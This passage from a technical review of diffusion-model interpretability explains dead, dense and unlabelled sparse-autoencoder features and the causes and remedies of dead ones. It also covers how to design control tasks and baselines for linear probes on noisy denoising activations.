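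An image generator would need a slightly different loop, because its features respond to a prompt and noise instead of a finished photograph. One could prompt the generator with each proposed concept and read the feature's activation during generation, repeating the sensitivity test of Surkov and colleagues until the label stops improving. One could also keep the noise fixed and change a single word of the prompt, such as "tiger" to "leopard", instead of editing photographs. A feature that merely reflects the wording of the prompt might still pass, so the score would also have to account for where the feature activates.

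Ferrando and colleagues (2026) take their labels from interventions. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the method adds a feature inside the image encoder of a vision-language model and then asks the language model to describe what it perceives. The label thus records an effect of the feature, and no activating images need to be collected. The method could be more direct for image generators, since their output is already a picture. A vision-language model could compare the images generated with and without the added feature and describe the difference. This label would describe what the feature makes the generator draw, so a co-occurring object, such as the cat in the carton, would distort the label only if adding the feature made the generator draw that object too. Surkov and colleagues had suitable pictures, made by activating one feature at a time with an empty prompt, but they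 did not show them to GPT-4o when it wrote the labels.

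## Dead, dense and uninterpretable features in sparse autoencoders

The labels discussed so far describe features that activate on images with something in common. Many dictionary entries don't fit that description. Dead features never activate, dense features activate on a large share of inputs, and some features activate on images in which nobody can find a pattern. For image generators, published rates of dead features range from zero to more than 99%, partly because the dictionaries differ and partly because researchers use different rules to count dead features.

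### How long a feature must stay silent

Nobody can check a feature on every possible input, so "dead" always means inactive over some window of inputs. Surkov and colleagues use a window of 10 million training examples, as does *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the language-model work whose training method they follow. Xu and colleagues use only 256,000 training tokens, where a token is one image position. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use 100,000 held-out examples. Shabalin and colleagues don't give a window for the dead-feature rates they report for FLUX.

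The length of the window matters most for rare features. If a feature is active at a fraction p of positions, and the positions are independent, the probability that it never activates in N positions is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). For p of one in a million and N of 256,000, this is e^(−0.256) = 0.77. A working feature this rare would look unused in 77% of such windows, but in fewer than one in 20,000 windows of 10 million positions.

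However, positions in the same image are not independent. A feature for accordions may be inactive for thousands of images and then active at a hundred neighbouring positions. Suppose it is active at a tenth of the positions in one image out of every 100,000, which is again one position in a million. If each image has 1,024 positions, as in SANA-Sprint, and the window consists of whole images, then 256,000 positions cover only 250 images.

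| Window | Looks unused if positions are independent | Looks unused if activity is clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 256,000 | 77% | 99.8% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 91% |

Shuffling positions from many images before training moves the figures back towards those in the middle column. There may also be few features this rare. Simon and colleagues found that the count of dead features levels off after about 100,000 examples in the kinds of models they tested, so most of the features they call dead probably are dead.

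Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a short window can still miss working features. They drew 184 features at random from each dictionary and checked how many were active in at least 64 different images. This should be a harder test than being active once in 256,000 tokens. But in one dictionary for Nitro-1-PixArt, 65.2% of the sampled features passed, while 56.3% of the whole dictionary counted as used. The standard error for a sample of 184 is about 4 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the gap.

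### Why features die

In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if its score is positive and among the k largest. A feature that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights get no training signal. It stays dead unless changes to other parts of the SAE make it active.

Simon and colleagues trace many of these deaths to the activations themselves. Let μ be the average activation and w a feature's encoder weights. Before training, when the biases are zero, the feature's score on an activation h splits into two parts:

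w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

Only the second part depends on the input. In their example, one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large entry gets +10 from it on every input and is always active, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active.

They measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random starting weights and 100,000 test examples, the expected share of features whose score is never positive is

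Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This gives almost none for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. It can't exceed 50%, because about half of all random directions point along μ rather than against it. TopK adds a second way to die, since the few features best aligned with μ win on every input. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the formula becomes Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), or 98% for γ = 15. AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, has a γ of about 15, and 98% of the features in its SAE were dead before training. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, including 37 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the rank correlation between γ and the rate of death was 0.82 for the first route and 0.89 for the second.

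The SAE subtracts a bias, b_pre, from every activation, so it could remove the offset by learning μ, but this was slow in experiments with artificial data. After 2 million training steps, b_pre had moved about 90% of the way to μ when γ was 20, and 50% to 70% of the way when γ was 30 or more. Centring sets b_pre to the average activation at the start of training, so the SAE doesn't have to learn the offset.

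Centring still helps when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, but it may not be enough, because TopK selects features aligned with those directions on most inputs. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Even with centring, 73% of features were dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end.

### The auxiliary loss

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced a remedy that works during training. It keeps a list of features that have been silent for the whole window and gives them a separate task, which is to rebuild whatever the active features missed. If e is the error h − h′, and e′ is a reconstruction of it from the highest-scoring dead features, the loss for one activation is

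‖h − h′‖² + α ‖e − e′‖²

Xu and colleagues set α to 1/32 and use up to 64 dead features. (Surkov and colleagues' formula has h instead of e in the second term, although they cite the same method.)

In the toy example with four features, A and B left an error of (0, 0.08, −0.06). If C were dead, the second term would train it to rebuild that error, which is exactly C's score of 0.10 times its direction of (0, 0.8, −0.6). If a dead feature pointed in a slightly different direction, the second term would move it towards C's direction. Once the feature's score is high enough to enter the top k, it takes part in the ordinary reconstruction.

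With this loss, Surkov and colleagues report no dead features on SDXL Turbo. *SAeUron* (2025), a method for removing concepts from diffusion models, uses the same loss and the same window of 10 million. Its SAE for the block up.1.1, trained for five passes over its data, has dead features, while its SAE for up.1.2, trained for ten, has none. Either the block or the longer training could explain the difference. In SAEs trained on language models, up to 90% of features died without remedies. With the auxiliary loss and an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder, 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million features.

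According to Simon and colleagues, the loss sets negative scores to zero before reconstructing the error, so it too provides no correction to a feature whose score is negative on every input. In their experiments, the loss mainly kept active features from dying during training and did little for features that were dead from the start because of an offset.

### Whitening on FLUX

When Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on FLUX activations without normalising them, more than 99% of features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss. Fewer than 1,000 features were alive, yet such SAEs could still explain more than 60% of the variance. They think this happens because the variance of FLUX activations is concentrated in the first few dozen principal components, far more than they would expect in a language model.

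If, for example, one component has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1, their variances are 10,000 and 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and ignores the second explains 10,000/10,001, or 99.99%, of the variance. A feature for the second component could explain at most the remaining 0.01%, however meaningful that component may be.

Whitening gives every principal component equal variance. It rotates the activations so that each entry corresponds to one component, subtracts the average and divides each entry by its standard deviation. With only two components, ignoring the second would then lose half of the explained variance. With whitened inputs, fewer than 30% of the FLUX features were dead. The team converts the SAE's output back to the original coordinates when using it on the generator.

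Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, without the rotation, worked about as well. This fits the observation that the directions with the most variance line up with individual entries of the activation, so a rotation would change little. Both treatments remove the offset and equalise the variances, so the experiment can't show which of these two steps mattered more. An offset plausibly played some part, because the auxiliary loss failed.

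The 30% on FLUX and the zero on SDXL Turbo are not directly comparable. The FLUX team trained on 30 million tokens, while the SDXL Turbo team collected 384 million activations per block. A feature that stayed inactive for 10 million tokens would be inactive for a third of the FLUX run. One of the FLUX dictionaries is also more than twelve times the size of those for SDXL Turbo, and the FLUX team trained its SAEs without the auxiliary loss, although it describes the loss as helpful in a footnote.

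### A survey of 150 dictionaries

Xu and colleagues varied these choices more systematically. They trained SAEs at five layers of both SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Every dictionary had 18,432 features for activations with 1,152 entries. They compared TopK, with k = 64, with two other types of SAE. L1 keeps every positive score but adds a penalty for the sum of the coefficients. JumpReLU sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. For each type they tried five treatments of the input: none, centring on the mean, centring on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all activations), and two kinds of rescaling. This gave 150 dictionaries (2 models × 5 layers × 3 SAE types × 5 input treatments).

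In every matched comparison, centring increased the share of features in use. The medians below are over the ten combinations of generator and layer, and were calculated for this report from the published results.

| SAE type | In use, no treatment | In use, mean-centred | Active in at least 64 images, mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64% | 99% | 75% |
| L1 | 9% | 45% | 41% |
| JumpReLU | 3% | 6% | 6% |

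Only the TopK dictionaries had the auxiliary loss, so the table doesn't show that TopK itself is better at keeping features alive. Each dictionary also came from a single training run, and Xu and colleagues cite work showing that different random starts can yield different features. The benefit of centring is better supported than any single figure because it appears consistently.

Rescaling the inputs was no substitute for centring them. One of the two rescaling methods, LayerNorm, standardises each activation across its own 1,152 entries, so an entry that is large at every position stays large. For TopK at layer 14 of SANA-Sprint, LayerNorm left 80.9% of features in use, compared with 78.2% for untreated inputs and 99.8% for centred ones. Readers can therefore infer little about dead features from a report that an SAE had "normalised inputs" unless they know which method was used.

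The most extreme TopK result came from layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt. Without centring, the SAE there had an explained variance of 0.9997 with only 1.5% of its features (about 276) in use. Only one of the 184 sampled features was active in at least 64 images. Mean-centring raised the share in use to only 7.4%, so an offset can't be the whole explanation. Variance concentrated in a few directions, as on FLUX, would fit these results better.

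The formula for explained variance may also overstate how well such dictionaries reconstruct activations. Xu and colleagues pool the entries of all activations and measure variance around a single overall average, so a constant offset in one entry counts as variation. For example, if activations had 1,152 entries, with one always at 1,000 and the rest varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a reconstruction that always returned 1,000 for the constant entry and zero for the others would score 0.999. It would score zero if each entry's variance were measured around its own average.

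A larger pool of live features gives researchers more to search, but it doesn't guarantee better steering.

### Dense features

A feature's firing rate is the share of positions at which it is active. If exactly k of n features are active at each position, the average firing rate is k/n. This average is about 3% (160/5,120) for the SDXL Turbo SAEs with the largest k and 0.1% (64/64,000) for the FLUX dictionary.

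A fixed threshold for "dense" is therefore stricter for some SAEs than for others. To fire at 10% of positions, a feature needs about three times the average firing rate on SDXL Turbo, but 100 times the average on FLUX. The firing rates of all features add up to k, so at most k/0.1 features can reach this threshold. That allows up to 1,600 dense features on SDXL Turbo, or 31% of the dictionary, but only 640 on FLUX, or 1%. A difference between the two SAEs' shares of dense features would mostly reflect their settings of k and n.

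A feature's firing rate also depends on whether it is measured per position or per image. A feature active at one of 256 positions in every image fires at 0.4% of positions but in 100% of images.

Very few features in the *SAeUron* dictionaries activate very frequently, but the paper's text gives no rate. Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for their own dictionaries, because the features in use must account for almost all of the average number active per position. At layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, the uncentred TopK dictionary has 64 active features per position and about 276 in use, so each of these is active at 23% of positions on average. At least 40 or so must be active at more than 10% of positions, or the rates could not add up to 64. An uncentred JumpReLU dictionary at layer 26 of SANA-Sprint has 218 active features per position and about 516 in use, which gives an average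 of 42%. By the same reasoning, at least 180 features exceed 10%, which is 1% of the whole dictionary but over a third of the features in use.

Dictionaries with many dead features also have high density here, because the few living features have to cover every input. The offset that Simon and colleagues describe could produce both. In their example, the feature with a weight of −0.01 is dead, while the one with a weight of +0.01 is active everywhere without responding to anything in the picture. Dense features of this kind are artefacts of the SAE's initialisation.

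Other dense features may carry real information that every position needs. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that the high-variance directions in FLUX might encode the noise in the compressed image or the location of each position, among other things. A feature for either could be useful even if it were active almost everywhere, because the size of its coefficient would carry the information. The labelling methods described earlier would have trouble with such a feature. For instance, Surkov and colleagues' prompt requires five images in which the feature is inactive, and a feature active in every image has none.

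Centring can distinguish the two explanations because it should remove only the density that comes from an offset. In the SANA-Sprint example, mean-centring doubled the share of JumpReLU features in use to 5.6% and cut their average firing rate from 42% to about 22%. An offset therefore seems to account for some of the density, but these features still fire far more often than those in a centred TopK dictionary at the same layer, which average 0.35%.

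### Features without a label

Rates of uninterpretable features are harder to obtain than rates of dead ones, because someone has to judge whether each feature is interpretable. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features in each of four SDXL Turbo blocks for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. They looked at activation maps, other strongly activating images and the effects of changing each feature, and called one of the nine in mid.0 "difficult to interpret". This doesn't give a reliable rate for the block, because the features were chosen for being highly active. Even in a random sample of nine, one failure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 50%. The team also found GPT-4o's feature captions unsatisfactory outside down.2.1, but they judged whole blocks and didn't report the share of features affected.

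Xu and colleagues screen features by count rather than by judgement, requiring each to be active in at least 64 images. In one dictionary of 18,432 features, 2,200 were active in none of the team's 10,000 images and another 478 in fewer than 64, so text queries cannot retrieve these 2,678 features (14.5%). They were excluded for lack of evidence, not because anyone looked at their images and found them meaningless. Meeting the requirement does not show that a feature has a meaning either.

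Any such share also depends on whether dead features are counted in the denominator. Shabalin and colleagues scored only features that activate, so a dictionary with 99% dead features could in principle score very well. Xu and colleagues' coherence scores show the same effect. Mean-centred JumpReLU dictionaries have a slightly higher median coherence than mean-centred TopK ones (0.234 against 0.225), but the score covers only sampled features with enough images, which are 6% of the sample for JumpReLU and 75% for TopK.

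The available evidence suggests that most features that mean-centring saves from dying are not filler. At layer 14 of SANA-Sprint, mean-centring brought nearly all TopK features into use, and coherence fell only from 0.236 to 0.227. On DINOv3, an image encoder, Simon and colleagues scored how closely the top images of each feature resemble each other. Almost no features had a meaningful score without centring, but most of the dictionary scored above zero with it.

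A feature may lack a label for several reasons besides having no meaning. The labelling method may be at fault, as it probably was for the jaw and suit-button features in up.0.0. A feature may also respond to two unrelated things, each of which would be easy to name alone. Xu and colleagues mention feature absorption, a problem known from language models, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. A feature for animals might then not activate on tigers and dogs because these have their own features, and the images that do activate it would suggest a category with unexplained gaps.

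A feature may have a meaning even if no short description fits the images that activate it most. Its activity might vary with position in the image, the noise level or part of the prompt, and changing it might alter the generated image in a consistent way that the top images don't suggest. Until someone has tested possibilities like these, it is more accurate to report that no label was found than that the feature has no meaning.

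## Linear probes on noisy activations, and the controls they need

A sparse autoencoder may miss much of what an activation contains. A linear probe is trained to predict one chosen property directly from the activation, so no one has to guess a label afterwards. But the probe can reach high accuracy for reasons that have little to do with what the generator computes.

### Training a probe at one denoising step

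Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer's activations encode the outline of the main object a fifth of the way through denoising. The researcher generates 2,000 images from different prompts and saves the layer's activations at that step. A segmentation model then marks the main object in each finished image, and the researcher shrinks these masks to the layer's grid. With a 16 × 16 grid, each image gives 256 pairs of an activation and a yes-or-no label. The researcher fits the probe's weights w and bias b on 1,600 images and tests them on the other 400. Because the activations come from a noisy step and the labels from the finished image, the probe has to predict an outline that may not be visible yet.

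It takes less work to start with real images that already have labels, add noise to them according to the denoising equation, and run the network once. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trains an independent probe for ImageNet classes at every layer boundary and noise level. Separate probes for each noise level make sense because the direction for a property may change between steps, so a probe trained at an early step could fail at a later one even though the information is still there.

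The split between training and test data also matters, because neighbouring positions in a picture have similar activations and usually the same label. If both sets contain positions from the same picture, the test data are largely near copies of the training data. Images made from the same prompt cause a milder version of this problem. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) therefore never uses the same prompt in both sets, though it studies models that generate human movement rather than images.

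Even with a clean split, accuracy can mislead. If the main object covers 30% of positions, a probe that always predicts "background" is right 70% of the time. For this reason, *From Edges to Depth* (2026), which probes a vision transformer that takes finished images as input, scores its boundary probes by average precision. Average precision measures how well a probe ranks boundary patches above the others, so a probe that always predicts the majority class scores low.

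### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They worked with ELMo, an older language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. The probes had to predict the word's part of speech from this vector, with 45 categories to choose from. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives one of the 45 categories at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "love" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its vector and remembering the category assigned to it. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

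selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is the most accurate by 0.1 percentage points but by far the least selective. It gets 92.8% of the random labels right, so recognising words and remembering their usual category might account for most of its score on the real task. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence that the vectors themselves distinguish parts of speech. However, the linear probe still learns 71.2% of the random labels, so restricting a probe to be linear does not prevent it from memorising a lot.

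Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The probe may have scored slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Other researchers have criticised this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words can change category with context, whereas the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so the two tasks differ in more than their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe at all. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Success on the control task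 also depends partly on the representation, which contains the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation. This penalises complicated probes directly and avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

Control tasks are still useful despite these objections, but low selectivity shows only that something easy to read from the representation, such as word identity, could account for much of the score. The researcher still has to work out what it is.

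### A control task for images

In images, position plays much the same role as word identity. Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the row and column of each activation entering the four SDXL Turbo blocks they studied. On held-out data, the probes were right 97.9% of the time for down.2.1, 98.5% for mid.0, 99.4% for up.0.0 and 95.6% for up.0.1. Guessing one of 16 rows would be right about 6% of the time. SDXL Turbo adds no explicit position signal to its image grid, so the information must come from something else, perhaps from how convolutions treat the edges of the picture.

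A probe for the main object can exploit this, because main objects tend to be near the centre. Suppose each of 64 central positions shows the main object in 90% of images, and each of the other 192 positions shows it in 10%. Overall, the object covers 30% of positions. A probe that always predicts "background" is then 70% accurate, and one that uses only position, predicting "object" in the centre and "background" elsewhere, is 90% accurate. Suppose also that the real probe is 94% accurate. The table compares three ways of shuffling the labels for the control task, assuming that the control probe makes full use of position.

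| What the researcher shuffles | Regularities that survive | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels, across all images and positions | Overall share of object | 70% | 24 |
| Labels at the same position, among images | Overall share and central placement | 90% | 4 |
| Whole label maps, among images | Overall share, central placement and smooth outlines | 90% | 4 |

Shuffling individual labels across the whole data set makes the control too easy to beat. It removes the tendency of labeled objects to be near the center of the image, so the real probe can outperform the control just by learning where objects usually are.

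The last two controls have the same expected accuracy here, but they differ in how certain they make the result look. Suppose the test set has 100 images, and so 25,600 labels. If all labels were independent, the standard error of a 90% accuracy would be about 0.2 percentage points, and a lead of one point would look decisive. But real labels come in patches, and the probe tends to get a whole patch right or wrong. With ten patches per image, there would be only 1,000 independent outcomes, so the standard error would be about 0.9 points and the same lead could easily be chance. Shuffling whole maps keeps each map's patches intact, so the control scores from many such shuffles vary by about the right amount.

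To build the control, the researcher pairs each image's activations with another image's label map, shuffling the training and test sets separately, and retrains the probe with the same settings. If several images share a prompt, shuffling label maps only among those images also preserves whatever the prompt predicts, such as a large face for "portrait".

A probe can't solve this control by memorising labels, as it can the word task, because no test image appeared in training. It can predict a test image's borrowed map only from general regularities. A closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's task needs to label something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, gives every position in a chain of reasoning one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. It also uses a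 second control, which shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis had positive selectivity against the shuffled labels. An image researcher could assign a fixed random label to each of the 256 grid positions. A linear probe would probably do well on this task, given how accurately Surkov and colleagues' probes recovered position. If it did, a probe for any property tied to a particular part of the picture might also be relying on position.

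### Baselines that change the input

In a control task, researchers change the labels and keep the activations. For a baseline, they keep the real labels but train the same kind of probe on something other than the trained network's activations.

| What the baseline probe reads | Explanation it can support or rule out |
|---|---|
| Noisy latent at the same step | The property was already readable in the network's input |
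| Activations of an untrained network | The architecture passes the property on without having learned anything |
| Prompt embedding | The text encoder supplied the property |
| Final clean latent | The property is just as readable in the finished compressed image |
| Clean-image estimate at the same step | The network's current output already contains the property |

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *From Seeds to Semantics* that the first baseline matters even at early steps, where the noisy latent looks like pure noise. They used DDIM sampling, which adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the finished image and in principle already contains everything about it. How much of that information can be extracted in practice depends on the kind of probe. They trained convolutional networks on the noisy images of small generators that take no prompts, and these networks predicted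 classes and facial attributes above chance from the starting noise alone. As a control, they retrained the probes on permuted labels to check that arbitrary labels don't generalise to new trajectories.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues also added fresh noise to finished images, matching the original noise level, and trained probes on those. For the attribute "smiling", probes on the original trajectories were up to 14.4 percentage points more accurate. If a researcher records activations during generation, the baseline should therefore use the same latents that the network received, because a baseline on freshly noised images would be too weak.

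The input baseline matters even more when a generator's input already carries class information. *Residual-Stream Burden* includes a generator that denoises the output of DINOv2, an image encoder, instead of an ordinary compressed picture. A linear probe on this input reached 80.49% accuracy on ImageNet classes before any denoising layer had processed it. High class accuracy inside such a network would therefore be weak evidence that the denoising layers added class information.

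The second baseline uses a copy of the network with random weights, like the earlier control for feature labels. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) repeats its whole procedure on three U-Nets with random weights. *From Edges to Depth* pairs every probe on its trained transformer with one on a randomly initialised copy, for a total of 52 probes (13 layers × 2 probe types × 2 sets of weights).

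A weaker control replaces the activations with random vectors of the same length. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) does this for probes of three-dimensional structure in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Within 30 training steps, the probes on real activations reached an overlap score of about 0.36 to 0.65, while those on random vectors levelled off near 0.08. The gap shows that the probes used information in the real activations. But random vectors contain nothing about the input, whereas even an untrained network passes on edges, colours and positions, so the gap doesn't show that the probes needed anything Stable Diffusion had learned. The paper also trained and evaluated each probe in this comparison on the same sample.

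Searching many layers and steps can also produce false positives, which none of the baselines prevents. The illusion study searched 246 combinations of layer and step. If there were no effect anywhere and each combination had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 12 would appear significant. The study therefore shuffled its labels 10,000 times and recorded the largest effect across all combinations each time. The largest effect with the real labels has to be high relative to that distribution, because exceeding a single random result isn't enough.

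### How much comes from the prompt

The prompt baseline changed the conclusion that Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) reached in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*. They generated 50 images for each of a set of single-noun prompts, such as "bear", and used human ratings of each noun on more than 200 attributes, such as whether the object is dangerous. They fitted linear probes to the text encoder's layers and, at each of 50 denoising steps, to the U-Net's narrow middle and its output. Of the probes on the final output, 99.74% predicted their attribute significantly better than chance.

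The final layers of the text encoder predicted the ratings best. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the text encoder determines the meaning and that the denoising process turns it into a picture. Without the prompt baseline, the result above would suggest that the denoising network itself encodes rich information about objects.

However, the experiment favours the text encoder, because each rating belongs to a noun. All 50 pictures of bears have the same label, so differences between them can't improve the prediction. Predicting the bear's position would be a fairer test of the denoising network, because position varies between images with the same prompt. Ghorbani's within-prompt score isolates this kind of variation by subtracting each prompt's average from both the labels and the predictions, then correlating what remains.

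Braunstein and colleagues' significance test also has a narrower purpose than a control task. It shuffles the ratings but keeps the predictions of the probe fitted to the real ones, so it shows only that these predictions beat chance. They would have had to retrain the probe on the shuffled ratings to find out how well it can learn arbitrary ones. *Residual-Stream Burden* avoids the prompt problem in another way, by giving its generators an empty class condition so that a probe cannot read the class from the instruction.

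### The model's own estimate of the clean image

The most demanding baseline uses what the network has already put out at the same step. In the denoising equation, x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e, put the network's prediction ê in place of the true noise e. Subtracting the noise term and dividing by the image's weight then gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √(a_t)

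At step 500 of the schedule described earlier, the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. If one entry has x_0 = 1 and e = 0.5, then x_t is 0.76. If the network predicts noise of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the estimate of x_0 is 1.17, because dividing by 0.28 turns the error of 0.05 into one of 0.17. For rectified flow, where the network predicts e − x_0, the estimate is x_t minus t times the prediction.

The network computes this estimate from its activations, the noisy latent and, if later layers also receive the text, the prompt. The estimate therefore can't contain information about the finished image that isn't in those inputs. It may contain less, or contain the same information in a form that a linear probe can't use. A probe on the activations may therefore beat a linear probe on the estimate even if the activations contain no information about the finished image that the estimate lacks.

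Ghorbani tested this with MDM and MotionDiffuse, two kinds of diffusion model that turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement. These models suit the question because the joint positions determine every label exactly. He recorded activations from all eight layers at six denoising steps for 6,000 motions from two versions of MDM and 3,000 from MotionDiffuse. He also generated another 2,940 motions per model from prompts about jumping. He trained the probes to predict properties of the finished motion, such as how balanced the body is, whether it is in the air and how fast it falls.

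In the usual comparison, the layers seemed to contain more information about balance than the model's estimate did. A fifth of the way through denoising, the best layer of the 50-step MDM predicted balance with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.838, compared with 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate and 0.383 for one on the noisy input. Ghorbani then allowed the same choice of linear and nonlinear probes for the layers and the estimate, tuning them on prompts outside the training set. He also gave the probes on the estimate physical quantities computed from the estimated joints. Finally, he measured how much adding a layer's activations improved predictions made from the estimate.

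| Property of the finished motion | Model | Estimate | Layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance (R²) | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| In the air (AUC) | MDM, 50 steps | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate in jumps (R²) | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate in jumps (R²) | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

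(AUC measures how well the predictions separate two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect score.)

The layer added nothing measurable for balance or flight. An insensitive method could produce the same null result, so Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer that should have raised the R² for balance by 0.005. The method detected the signal and measured a gain of 0.013.

The fall rate was the exception. On the 50-step MDM, the layer raised R² by 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. The gain fell to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and below 0.02 by 60%, as the estimate improved. The gain on MotionDiffuse was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two repeated fits. So the layers may briefly contain usable information that the estimate lacks, but the effect is much smaller and rarer than the usual comparison suggests.

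The amount of training data can also reverse such comparisons. With 25 training prompts, a simple balance measurement on the estimated joints scored 0.783, the tuned probe on the estimate 0.757, and the tuned probe on the layer 0.617. With 50 or more, the tuned probe on the estimate scored highest. A study with a small data set could therefore pick the wrong method as best even if it includes the right baseline.

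None of this establishes what would happen with images. Physical labels are easy to compute from joint positions, but an early estimate of an image is blurred, and another model has to produce an outline or depth map. The closest comparison for images is in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which predicts the quality of the finished picture from early activations. Its baseline decodes the clean-image estimate and scores it with a standard evaluator. The probe does better, but it was trained on early, incomplete pictures, while the evaluator was designed for finished ones. A fair test would also train a predictor on the early estimates.

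The final clean latent needs the same care, because a linear probe can miss information that the latent contains. Ghorbani re-examined a claim by Esmati and colleagues (2026) about video generators. A linear probe on a generator's layers can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, but a linear probe on the clean compressed video performed at chance. This seemed to show that the generator had constructed the information. Ghorbani measured how much each part of a 4 × 4 grid changed from frame to frame and fitted a linear probe to those measurements. The probe picked the possible video from a pair 77.9% of the time, so the clean latent already contained the information, but not in a linear form. A linear probe could miss an image property such as texture contrast in the same way.

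### Which controls recent image studies ran

*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) finds that details of the prompt become harder to read in the deeper layers of SD3- and FLUX-type diffusion transformers. Low probe accuracy could mean that the details are lost or that the network has rearranged them, so the paper also tests stronger probes. These recover little more, but the paper does not claim that the information is gone. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) instead uses convolutional probes to predict image quality early and save computation. Its predictions had a rank correlation with final quality of 0.76 for SDXL and 0.72 for Qwen-Image. For this purpose, it matters little whether the information came from the prompt or the denoising network.

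| Study | Target of the probe | Controls and baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Braunstein and colleagues | Human ratings of objects | Text encoder; shuffled ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Class or facial attribute, read from noisy images | Permuted labels; freshly noised images; sampling with added randomness |
| *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* | Visual illusions | Untrained U-Nets; shuffled pixels; matched noise; shuffled labels |
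| *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* | ImageNet class | Noisy input; empty class condition |
| *Geometry Without Coordinates* | Three-dimensional structure | Random vectors of equal length |
| *Prompt Reinjection* | Details of the prompt | Stronger probes |
| *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Final image quality | Standard evaluator on the clean-image estimate |
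| *Diffusion Probe* | Final image quality | Comparison across denoising steps |

The studies in the table share very few controls, so their accuracies aren't comparable as evidence about what the networks learned. Position is less of a concern for the several studies that predict one label for the whole image. For studies that predict outlines or depth, shuffling whole label maps would be an easy control to add. Ghorbani's review of earlier work, which covers both image-quality studies, found none that compared activations with an equally flexible and well-tuned readout of the clean estimate.

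### Readable information that the model does not use

A probe that passes all these tests shows only that the property is readable. The later layers may still not use it. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) gives an example from the text encoder's output, which is passed to the generator. The study uses prompts that mention an object that should not be visible, for example because it is a figure of speech or exists only in a character's mind. For most types of prompt, a linear probe on the encoder's vector for the object's name could predict whether the object should appear. Qwen-Image's encoder can also answer questions, and when asked directly, it was right for 75% of the mental-state prompts and 84% of the figurative ones. Qwen-Image still drew the unwanted object in more than half of the cases.

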